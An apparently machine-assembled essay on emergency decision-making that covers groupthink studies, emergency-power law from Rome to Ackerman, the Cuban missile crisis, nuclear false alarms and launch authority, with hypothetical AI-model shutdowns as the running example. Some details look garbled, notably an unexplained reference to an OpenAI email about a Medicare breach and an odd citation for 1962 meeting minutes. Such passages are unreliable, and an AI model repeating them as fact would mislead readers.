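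Researchers have since tested Janis's theory of groupthink, and their results have not supported parts of it. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed studies of historical decisions and 11 laboratory studies. In the most ambitious historical study, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared accounts of ten decisions with profiles of good and bad group discussion. They found that faulty structures and procedures predicted groupthink, but close-knit groups and stressful situations did not. In a reanalysis of Janis's cases, Clark McCauley likewise found that time pressure did not predict it. McCauley also divided the Cuban missile crisis decision into two stages, a hasty agreement to respond militarily and then a careful choice of how to do so.

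Leaders who push their own view matter more. In several laboratory studies, groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. When leaders announced their preferred solution early, their groups tended to go along with it, even though members privately agreed with it less. A prime minister can avoid this by speaking last, which takes no extra time.

Accountability seems to help too. In an experiment by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, groups whose members expected to answer for their decision found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally and chose less risky options. A follow-up found similar effects in groups of men but not in groups of women. Together, these results give limited support to Bovens's point that people decide differently when they expect someone to judge them.

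Good procedure is also associated with better results. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth scored American decisions in 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for faults such as neglecting alternatives. The more faults they found, the worse the outcome tended to be for American interests. The evidence is suggestive, but historians who know a decision ended badly may describe the meetings as worse than they were. Critics also doubt that groupthink is a single syndrome. According to an article in The Psychologist, there is no evidence that its supposed features occur together. A government can still fix the faulty procedures whether or not they form a syndrome.

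### Experts who decide in seconds

Some jobs require very quick decisions. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews about difficult incidents with 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. The officers made 78% of these decisions in under a minute. At 127 of the 156 points, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works, without comparing options.

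One officer was leading a crew spraying water on a fire at the back of a house. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. The officer didn't know why, but ordered everyone out. The real fire was in the basement, and within a minute the floor collapsed.

The study does not show that fast intuition works as well as stories like this suggest. The researchers did not score whether the decisions were right, and they noticed some errors. They also relied on officers' memories and often had to infer what the alternatives had been. The most useful finding for governments comes from a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the officers had fought before. They consciously compared options at eight of 22 decision points, versus ten of 134 in the other incidents, and eventually brought in consultants.

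Kahneman, who studied bad intuitions, and Klein, who studied good ones, expected to disagree when they wrote together. They concluded that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the situation has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. The expert's own feeling of certainty is not a reliable sign of skill. Fire officers usually meet both conditions, but political forecasters don't. They cite Tetlock's finding that experts predicted long-term political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

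Hardly any minister has had enough practice with AI emergencies to develop a trained intuition about them, but some advisers may have one about part of the problem. A security engineer who has dealt with hundreds of break-ins may be able to sense that an attacker is still inside a network, but the engineer's hunch about how a foreign government will react deserves no special weight.

### What the rule leaves out

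People can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about what to do, because there is no neutral way to weigh a poisoned water supply against a month without a tool that people use for their work. If one minister thinks a needless shutdown costs £40 million and another thinks £150 million, their thresholds for acting are 29% and 60%. After one alarm, the first would act and the second would not. More laboratory tests might bring them to the same decision, but would not settle whose values were better.

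The probabilities may be guesses as well. A new kind of danger has no record of true and false warnings, so the starting figure of 20% could as easily have been 5% or 40%. One alarm would raise 5% to about 17% and 40% to about 73%. Only the second is above the 29% threshold for taking the model offline, but both are above the 9% threshold for blocking some requests. Officials who disagree about the odds may therefore still agree on a measure that is reversible and causes little disruption, and I think this is the best argument for having one ready.

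The rule also treats each alarm separately, although people remember earlier ones. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled weather warnings on the assumption that people obey them less after false alarms, and found that the best threshold could then be higher than the one the simple rule gives. A government that issues warnings at a probability of 9% may find that fewer people follow its warnings when the probability reaches 90%.

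Finally, the rule is based on the total cost, regardless of who pays it. Suppose £30 million of the £40 million cost would fall on foreign users, who have no vote. Ministers who counted only the other £10 million would use a threshold of 9% instead of 29%, and would shut down models far too readily. Compensating the foreign users would move some of their cost into the government's own budget. Even a short call to the people affected would help, because they often know the cost better than ministers do.

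## May a government suspend ordinary rules in an emergency?

A minister may conclude that acting now is better than waiting, but find that the law forbids it. Suppose the government that received the warning about its water companies has 72 hours to take the AI model offline, but the only relevant statute requires it to give the developer 14 days' notice. The minister can obey the statute and risk the warning being true, or break it and hope to be forgiven afterwards. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several solutions, and one of the oldest comes from ancient Rome.

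### Dictators with a time limit

The Roman Republic had a special office for emergencies, which Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, calls the first great experiment of its kind. When danger threatened, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who headed the government, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had little to gain from exaggerating the danger. The dictator had the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. He had to leave office within six months and could not renew his term. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and Ackerman reports that none broke the time limit. Sulla and Julius Caesar later revived the title without that limit and used it to rule alone.

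In 1948 the political scientist Clinton Rossiter argued that modern democracies could have a "constitutional dictatorship" too, and listed eleven conditions for it. For example, the people who decide to start one should not be the people who receive the extra powers, and officials should answer for their actions once it is over. Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law*, points out that Rossiter's greatest modern example, Abraham Lincoln, broke the condition about who decides. Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention, without first asking Congress. Several of Rossiter's other conditions depend on what is necessary, and Dyzenhaus objects that the dictator decides what is necessary. A six-month limit is harder to get around, because anyone can check whether six months have passed.

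Ackerman doubts that the Roman office would work today, because countries choose experienced leaders and replacing them just as a crisis begins would be odd. A modern government can still require that the person who identifies an emergency not be the one who gains power from it, as the town with the cracked bridge did by requiring an engineer's certificate.

The philosopher John Locke left the judgement to the ruler. In a passage that Dyzenhaus quotes, Locke defined prerogative as "nothing but the Power of doing publick good without a Rule", and he allowed rulers to use it against the law as well as where no law applied. Rulers may use this power only for the public good, but they are the first to decide what that requires. Locke thought that people could ultimately resist a ruler who abused it, but resistance is little help when a minister makes an honest mistake in a decision taken over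 a weekend.

### Can any rule decide what counts as an emergency?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, argued in the 1920s that law cannot govern a true emergency. He reasoned that no legislature can list every danger in advance, so someone has to decide whether the present one falls outside the ordinary rules. Schmitt concluded that whoever makes this decision holds the real power in a state, writing, "Sovereign is he who decides on the state of exception." As Dyzenhaus explains, Schmitt thought that parliaments and courts could not act decisively enough to make the decision, which left the executive.

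A legislature can settle in advance who may declare an emergency and when it ends, as the Romans did, even though Schmitt was right that nobody can foresee every danger. A follower of Schmitt might reply that such rules hold only until a ruler decides to ignore them.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and identified 115, about 13%, as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government had no right to declare it, broke the constitution's rules during it or kept it going for too long. Unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more likely under autocrats. Schmitt's claim therefore seems to fit governments that fear for their own survival better than it fits emergencies in general.

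Bjørnskov and colleagues looked at 97 emergencies that followed domestic events and found that unlawful ones were more likely where the constitution allowed emergencies on more grounds. This is evidence against the possibility that the 13% is misleadingly low because some constitutions are so generous that governments rarely need to break them.

### Should courts and legislatures defer?

*Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, by the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, uses Schmitt's work to explain how the United States handles crises. It argues that legislators have neither the motive nor the information to prepare for a crisis, and cannot manage one once it has begun. They therefore give the executive broad new powers and hope for the best, while the courts become involved much later.

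The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 largely fits this account. Congress authorised military force within a week and passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, within seven weeks. The Supreme Court did not rule on the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004. In 2008 it held that Congress had unconstitutionally denied habeas corpus to prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, but even then it did not order anyone's release.

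Posner and Vermeule also think that judges and legislators should defer to the executive. According to *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, they argue in their book *Terror in the Balance* that the executive is, on average, better at national security and quicker to act. They add that when the executive makes mistakes, there is little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve matters.

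Posner and Vermeule's prediction is better supported than their advice, though politicians resisted more than the word "defer" suggests. They themselves report that Congress cut back the administration's proposals substantially after the 2001 attacks. In the 2008 financial crisis, the House of Representatives voted down the first rescue bill, and President Bush, who had by then lost much of his popularity and credibility, claimed less power than before.

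The executive's speed is a good reason to let it act first, but not to trust it without review afterwards. The case for deferring to its competence is also weaker when officials depend on a company for the facts, as they often do with AI.

Other scholars want courts to defer only on some questions. Rytter, in *Human Rights and Judicial Review in Times of Emergency or Crisis*, argues that judges should generally be more cautious about second-guessing the seriousness of a threat than about reviewing the government's response. Laur (2024) argues that emergencies have become too common for courts to defer on the assumption that they are exceptional and temporary. Laur studies two questions that European courts can ask: whether the circumstances that justify an emergency power exist, and whether officials have used the power for another purpose. In the water case, a judge who followed Rytter might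 accept that the model was dangerous and ask whether a complete shutdown went too far. A judge who followed Laur would also want to see the laboratory reports to check whether the danger was real.

### Break the law and own up

The law professor Oren Gross would let officials break the law to protect the public in a grave emergency, if they admit it openly. The people, usually through their legislature, then decide whether to approve the act or hold the official liable. Because officials cannot know what the people will decide, they have a reason not to break the law unless they are convinced that they must. The act remains illegal unless the people approve it, so courts do not have to stretch the law to allow it, which would set a bad precedent.

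In the water case, the minister would order the shutdown on Friday, announce that the order broke the notice rule, and ask the legislature to approve it. If the legislature refused, the minister might have to resign and pay damages. Lincoln received this kind of approval. Posner and Vermeule note that many of his emergency acts were illegal or legally doubtful, and that Congress ratified them afterwards.

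Ackerman objects that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue during a panic may try to prolong the panic. The people who judge an official's illegal act may also still be frightened, and most of them may not have been harmed by it, so a majority could forgive a minister for detaining a few hundred innocent foreigners. The scheme also depends on officials admitting what they did. When the NSA privately asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research, it gave the public nothing to approve or reject, whether or not the request was lawful.

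### Keep the law in force

Dyzenhaus argues that law must govern emergencies too, and that a statute alone does not satisfy the rule of law. A government that passes a statute allowing it to lock people up without giving reasons has only rule by law. The rule of law also requires officials to respect legal principles such as individual liberty, and judges to hold them to those principles.

Judges have often failed to check the use of emergency powers. During the Second World War, a British regulation let a minister detain people if he had "reasonable cause to believe" they had hostile origins or associations. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942), the House of Lords held, with only Lord Atkin dissenting, that the minister's own belief was enough. In the 1960s South Africa's highest court followed the majority's reasoning when it refused to order reading and writing materials for Albie Sachs,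 an opponent of apartheid whom the police were holding without trial. Dyzenhaus argues that this decision gave the security forces a sense that they could torture detainees with impunity.

A court that approves whatever the government does may therefore be worse than no court, because it makes abuse look lawful. Dyzenhaus wants judges who can no longer do their job to say so publicly. The history supports the warning about empty review, but it also shows how much Dyzenhaus expects of judges. Lord Atkin was outvoted four to one while his country was fighting for its survival, even though its judiciary was independent.

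Elaine Scarry, in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), suggests doing much of the thinking before an emergency. Governments often claim that an emergency leaves no time for deliberation, but a rescuer can start CPR within seconds because other people worked out the steps and the rescuer has practised them. A government could write and rehearse a procedure for stopping an AI model, including whom to call and which judge is on duty. Rehearsal works best for dangers that resemble earlier ones, as the fire officers found at the oil pumping station.

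### Rising majorities

Ackerman argued that emergency powers after a terrorist attack should reassure a frightened public and help prevent a second attack, without leaving permanent restrictions behind. He did not think that terrorism threatened the existence of Western democracies. Under his scheme, the executive may act alone only until the legislature can meet to consider the emergency, which should take no more than a week if it is in session and two if it is not. The emergency then lapses unless a majority approves it for two or three months. Renewing it for another two months requires 60% of the vote, the next renewal 70%, and every later one 80%.

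Suppose terrorists attack on 1 March, while a 200-seat legislature is in session. The governing party has 110 seats, every member votes, and each approval lasts two months.

| Date | Votes needed to continue | Opposition votes the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | None, as the executive may act alone | None |
| 8 March | 101 | None |
| 8 May | 120 | 10 |
| 8 July | 140 | 30 |
| 8 September, then every two months | 160 | 50 |

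In March the government can win without opposition votes. By September, 41 of the 90 opposition members can end the emergency. To declare a new one the next day, the government would still need an 80% majority. That requirement falls back to 50% in steps over the following six months.

Ackerman expects the later votes to influence the government from the start, because a president who will need 30 opposition votes in July has a reason not to abuse the powers in April. The president also has a reason to hide any abuse, so Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, along with immediate access to all documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates from its own members to chair each committee, and the majority would choose one. The committees would decide how much to publish and report to the legislature before every renewal.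 After the emergency, an opposition-led inquiry would have a year to publish its findings.

South Africa's constitution contains a simpler version. A simple majority can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once for up to three months, after which every extension requires 60%. Ackerman notes that the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, so it could have passed every extension alone. If later extensions had required 70%, it would have needed 14 more votes. Poland's constitution allows 90 days and a single extension of 60 days, after which the emergency must end even if the danger continues. Ackerman thinks this fixed limit invites governments to break the law.

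Requiring rising majorities could also end a measure while it is still needed. Ackerman expects that 80% of legislators would vote to continue if terrorists kept striking. Such a majority is less likely for a less visible danger, such as a software flaw that takes a year to repair, because people may stop worrying before it is fixed. Still, by September the legislature has had six months to hold hearings and pass an ordinary law.

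Dyzenhaus asks why judges would enforce this scheme if, as Ackerman believes, they cannot be relied on to restrain the executive in an emergency. One answer is that judges can count votes even when they cannot assess secret intelligence. But if a president ignored their ruling, the scheme would depend on public opinion. Ackerman hopes the ruling would at least make the president's supporters hesitate.

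### Can an emergency justify permanent change?

Chachko and Linos (2024), in *Emergency Powers for Good*, argue that governments may sometimes use an emergency to transform policy. Most theories of emergency power assume instead that the government should restore normal life. Under existing doctrine, courts ask whether a measure is necessary and proportionate to the crisis, and a measure that goes well beyond restoring normal life would fail that test.

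In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos propose replacing proportionality with two requirements. An emergency measure must have broad support across parties and institutions, and it must not disproportionately burden vulnerable groups, even indirectly. The usual requirements that the crisis be severe and the measure be transparent and time-limited still apply. Chachko and Linos intend the test for courts in stable democracies. In their view, President Biden's forgiveness of student loans and President Trump's border wall both fail it, while President Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 passes.

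Schmidt and Kimbrell reject the test in *Unlawful Actions for Good*. They work for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns to limit emergency powers. They argue that fear produces a "mirage of consensus", because the public rallies round its leaders and opponents keep quiet. A transformative measure then outlives the agreement that justified it. They also think the test is so flexible that its users can approve whatever they like. Many Republicans opposed the car rescue, and the Senate had already voted down a bill for it. The supporters Chachko and Linos had listed were President Bush and three leading Democrats. Schmidt and Kimbrell add that democracies can already establish consensus by passing a law.

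Chachko and Linos reply that their critics ignored the rule protecting vulnerable groups, which even a unanimous measure must satisfy. They add that time limits stop a consensus based on fear from becoming permanent. This answers only part of the objection. A frightened legislature could agree on a measure that burdened everybody equally, and a time limit does little once the government has spent the money. The car rescue is also a poor example of broad consensus. But asking for the opposition's support is a useful safeguard, and a minister can do it by telephone in an hour.

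### Do emergency powers save lives?

In *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) tested whether emergency powers help governments protect people. They chose natural disasters because governments do not decide when an earthquake happens. They scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and on the powers it gained by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. Their first analysis used up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and allowed for differences in the number of people affected, national income and the form of government.

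Disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more power. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this pattern. Basic rights also suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

The pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If emergency powers caused the deaths, one would expect most of the harm to occur while officials were using them. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may also prepare badly for floods, for reasons the analysis did not capture. The evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that broader powers save lives, but a weaker reason to believe that they cause deaths. It also covers only natural disasters, in which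 the government has no enemy and the public can see the damage.

Elsewhere in the same book, Bjørnskov and Voigt report that at least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Where the rules made emergencies easier to declare, governments declared more of them after natural disasters but not after political turmoil, so procedural hurdles may have the least effect on the governments that most need restraining.

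### A decision due in 72 hours

Nearly all of these writers would let the executive act first in the water case, since no legislature can hold a proper debate in a weekend. Most of them also want somebody other than the minister to judge the decision afterwards. Schmitt sees no role for such a judge, and Posner and Vermeule would want a lenient one.

They disagree most sharply about the 14 days' notice. Gross would let the minister ignore the requirement and then admit having done so. Dyzenhaus thinks the minister needs a lawful basis for the order, so the legislature should have created an exception for urgent cases, with a judge to supervise it. Ackerman's emergency powers would not be available, because they require an actual, major attack, as Dyzenhaus notes, and the government has only a warning. That condition protects people from invented threats, but it would also make the government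 wait until somebody had poisoned the water before using the powers.

If the minister shuts the model down, the legislature can vote a week later to have it switched back on. But if the minister instead publishes details of the flaw so that water companies can repair it, those details stay public even if the decision later fails to win Gross's ratification or Ackerman's rising majorities. The judge, the outside engineer and the leader of the opposition therefore all have to hear about a step like that before Monday.

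## How were decisions made when nuclear war seemed hours or minutes away?

In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers spent six days choosing how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. A president who learned today that missiles were heading for the United States might have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond.

### Six days in October

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for medium-range missiles in Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October and called in a group of advisers, later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. He secretly taped many of its meetings, so historians can compare what its members said with what they later remembered.

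At the first meeting on the Cuban missile crisis, on 16 October 1962, Kennedy's advisers mostly discussed what to bomb. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought a broad air strike might kill two or three thousand Cubans. According to the JFK Library's transcript, Kennedy ended by saying, "We're certainly going to do number one," which meant bombing the missile sites, but he had not decided whether to bomb airfields or invade as well. That evening McNamara said the air force could strike as early as Saturday, 20 October, and Kennedy told him to prepare. Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* shows that McNamara also described a blockade but thought it had "major defects".

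The CIA expected the Soviet missile sites in Cuba to be fully operational within two weeks, and McNamara opposed bombing them after that because the Soviets might fire any missile that survived. Kennedy was partly responsible for the deadline because he had declared in September that he would not tolerate such missiles. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he remarked on the first evening of the crisis. McNamara thought the missiles did not change the military balance at all, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought they changed it substantially.

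The government had also lost time before the crisis began. No U-2 flew over Cuba between 29 August and 14 October, partly because of bad weather and partly because officials did not want to provoke anti-aircraft missile fire, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). On 5 October the CIA's director, John McCone, said that the Soviets would probably put medium-range missiles in Cuba, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, doubted it.

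Over the next few days the advisers worried about how allies would react to an attack, and many came to favour a blockade. On 19 October they formed two working groups, one to write the case for a blockade and the other for an air strike, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, recalled that the groups then swapped papers and criticised each other's plans. The next day President Kennedy listened to both sides for two hours and chose the blockade. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade can legally count as an act of war, and he kept the air strike ready in case the blockade failed.

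Kennedy could lift a quarantine in an afternoon or follow it with something harsher, but he could not take back a bombing raid. The Joint Chiefs were unimpressed with the quarantine plan, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told Kennedy it was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich", according to the transcripts in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001).

### What would a 24-hour limit have done?

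In *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy wrote that if the group had been given only 24 hours to decide, its choice would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". Graham Allison, a political scientist who studied Kennedy's private papers, says in the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (2012) that Kennedy had no doubt that, if forced to choose within 48 hours, his brother would have bombed the missile sites and then invaded.

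Robert Kennedy's memoir is not a reliable record of the meetings. Writing on History News Network, the historian Sheldon Stern, who has written three books on the tapes, rejects it as a historical source. The memoir presents Kennedy as a steady supporter of the quarantine, but on the tapes he asked, "Has a blockade ever brought anybody down?", and on 19 October he argued that it would be better for future generations to eliminate the threat now, according to History News Network. He was probably right about the 24-hour limit, though, because the president's own words on the first morning support it.

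Despite the extra time, the Joint Chiefs still favoured an attack on the last weekend, as they had on the first day. The president changed his mind after hearing people disagree. Robert Kennedy thought the disagreement mattered as much as the time, having often seen advisers adjust their opinions to what they thought the president wanted to hear. The president stayed away from some meetings, which fits evidence from groupthink research that people speak more freely when a leader holds back.

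### Congress hears at five o'clock

Kennedy briefed the leaders of Congress at 5 p.m. on 22 October, two hours before he announced the quarantine on television. He asked for any strong disagreements and got several. Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, wanted to invade. Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called the blockade "the worst of the alternatives" and wanted an all-out invasion as soon as possible, according to History News Network's *Cuban Missile Crisis, October 22*. Another senator asked whether the blockade would be legal if the Organization of American States did not support it. Kennedy replied that it probably would not be, but he would go ahead anyway, as McCone recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*, and the organisation later did support it.

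It isn't clear that keeping Congress out prevented a war, because nobody knows whether six days of argument would have changed the senators' minds. They were hearing about the missiles for the first time, and within 90 minutes they had reached roughly the view that Kennedy had held on his first morning. By the next day Russell was less critical, though he still wanted an air strike and an invasion, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the file, October 23*.

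Secrecy was a reasonable concern, because the Soviets could have hidden the missiles if they had known a strike was coming. Kennedy could still have brought in two or three congressional leaders on 18 October, when his advisers were already weighing the quarantine. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson had argued against consulting Congress or the allies, saying "we're not going to get much help out of them".

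### What the committee did not know

The Soviet Union had 158 nuclear warheads in Cuba by the time the quarantine began, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Ninety-eight of them were for short-range tactical weapons, which could have destroyed an American landing force or the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has shown that American intelligence did not detect any of the warheads. McNamara told the senators that about 8,000 Soviet military personnel were in Cuba, when there were actually almost 43,000.

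The CIA came close to finding the warheads that the Soviets were storing at Bejucal. On the first evening, its deputy director, Marshall Carter, told Kennedy that the site was the best candidate for a nuclear store. Analysts later ruled it out because they could see no guard posts or extra fencing, according to the National Security Archive.

Historians still disagree about whether Soviet commanders in Cuba had permission to use the tactical nuclear weapons. Officials in Moscow drafted an order allowing their use if the Americans attacked and the commanders could not reach Moscow, but the defence minister never signed it. Some Soviet veterans said they had received permission orally. On 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its orders, but the commanders still had the physical means to fire the weapons without them.

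That same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. According to Robert Kennedy, almost everyone on the ExComm then wanted to bomb the anti-aircraft sites the next morning. The president asked for proof that the plane had not crashed by accident, and put off the attack.

The advocates of invasion and most of their opponents therefore greatly underestimated its risks. Kennedy did not know about the tactical weapons when he chose the quarantine. But a reversible measure gives some protection against unforeseen dangers, because the government can stop when it discovers them.

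### The secret promise

On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested withdrawing his missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island. The next day he also demanded that the United States remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly answered the first letter and ignored the second. That evening he sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that there could be no official deal, but that the missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba on 28 October.

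The Kennedys hid the promise. Robert Kennedy crossed it out of his own report of the meeting. When Dobrynin brought a letter from Khrushchev that put the deal in writing, Robert Kennedy handed it back and said it could ruin his political career. The president misled three former presidents about the deal. He also helped two friendly journalists portray Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser for suggesting a similar trade, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). Theodore Sorensen, a former aide who edited *Thirteen Days*, removed the deal from the book and did not admit it until a conference in Moscow in 1989.

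Hiding the promise to withdraw US missiles from Turkey made Kennedy less accountable. Congress and the voters could question him only about a version of events in which he had won by firmness alone. Turkey and the other NATO allies could not ask whether he had traded away part of their defence, even though he was risking a Soviet attack on Turkey.

The case for secrecy was good at first. Openly trading away the missiles in Turkey might have split NATO, and Khrushchev accepted that Kennedy could not discuss the trade publicly. The case weakened considerably once the missiles had left Turkey in 1963, but officials kept the secret for another quarter of a century. During that time, anyone who studied the crisis to learn how to handle the next one was likely to overestimate the value of threats relative to concessions.

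### Three false alarms

Kennedy had days because the missiles were still on the ground. Officers who think that missiles are already in the air have only minutes.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Someone had fed a training exercise into the live warning system. Several command posts had seen the same attack on their screens, but this didn't confirm it because they all got their data from the same computer.

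On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he was only about half sure. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

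On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch. After a few minutes the Russians could tell that the rocket, which was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, would not land in Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin came close to launching. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach similarly sat in an inbox in Australia.

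### From warning to launch

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half that. The exact American procedure is secret, but former officers such as Bruce Blair, who served in a missile launch crew, have described its main steps.

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines | Within a minute or so of launch |
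| NORAD officers check the satellite and radar data and judge whether the attack is real | A few minutes |
| Military officers call the president and describe the options | As little as 30 seconds for the briefing |
| The president decides | Perhaps six minutes, and less if the missiles come from a nearby submarine |
| The president reads out a code from a card to prove who is speaking | Under a minute |
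| The Pentagon sends a coded order to the launch crews | A minute or two |
| The crews check the order against codes in their safes and turn their keys | A few minutes for missiles on land, and about 15 for submarines |

The pressure to decide quickly comes mainly from the 400 or so American missiles in underground silos. Russia knows where they are, so a president who waited for the first explosions might lose most of them. But the president could not recall the missiles after launching them, even if the warning turned out to be false.

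The US president can order a nuclear launch alone, although no single member of a launch crew can fire a missile. The president doesn't need the agreement of the defence secretary or Congress, and can give the order even if nobody has attacked. Officers may refuse an illegal order. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the US nuclear forces, said he would have raised any legal doubts before proceeding. When a senator asked what would have happened next, Kehler said he didn't know.

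### Should one person decide?

The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a way to restrain the armed forces. In August 1945, the day after an American plane dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his permission. The rule still protects the public from a reckless general, but it does nothing to stop a reckless president from ordering a strike.

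Since 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to stop the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised their use. It has not passed. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a quicker check. Before a first use, the defence secretary would have to certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal.

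Defenders of sole authority reply that nuclear weapons prevent attacks only if enemies believe the president can use them quickly. An enemy might attack while two officials argued, or kill one of them first. The United States has also promised to defend allies who rely on its willingness to use nuclear weapons first, and they might trust that promise less if it depended on a vote in Congress.

At the 2017 hearing, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. The argument about speed is strong in the first kind, where missiles may already be in flight, but much weaker in the second, because a president considering starting a nuclear war can usually take an hour to consult the attorney general. A congressional vote would take longer and might reveal the plan. Requiring a second official's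 consent would be a weak check if the president could dismiss anyone who refused, so the vice-president, whom a president cannot dismiss, might be a better choice than a cabinet member.

### How governments gained time

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph company that sent a boy on a bicycle to collect the embassy's messages, according to Awesome Stories' *The Secret Deal*. One of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full, and Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the missiles on the radio partly to save time.

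In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The "hotline" used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give leaders time to think. In June 1967, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American planes were flying towards the area. A hotline only helps if leaders are willing to use it, and in November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure line between the Russian and American presidents was not in use. Some researchers now propose similar lines for AI emergencies.

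Submarines gain time differently, because an enemy cannot easily find them at sea. A president can wait to see whether an attack is real and still be able to retaliate, which is a strong argument against launching on a warning alone. Waiting might mean losing the missiles in the silos, but it would avoid starting a nuclear war because a training tape was mistaken for an attack. In 2013 President Barack Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, but he kept the option.

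Governments can also prevent some alarms by announcing their tests. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents and some planned missile launches, and in 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every test of a long-range missile. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would continue to give notice under the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026. The inspections and regular data exchanges it required would have made it easier to judge whether an unusual movement of missiles was routine.

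### Keeping people in control

Some governments have promised not to leave nuclear decisions to machines. The United States, Britain and France committed to human control in 2022. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month Congress made it US policy that AI must not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear order. Russia has not joined either international statement.

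These promises are hard to verify, and they leave room for AI to analyse the warnings a leader would act on. A president with six minutes to respond to an attack shown on a screen is formally in control but has little chance to check whether the screen is wrong. Petrov was useful because he knew enough about the satellites to distrust them, and because his job allowed him to say so.

### The five tests

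| Test | The quarantine of 1962 | A launch on warning today |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The president, after six days of advice | The president alone |
| On what evidence? | Photographs that several agencies had studied, with nothing on the tactical warheads | Satellite and radar data a few minutes old |
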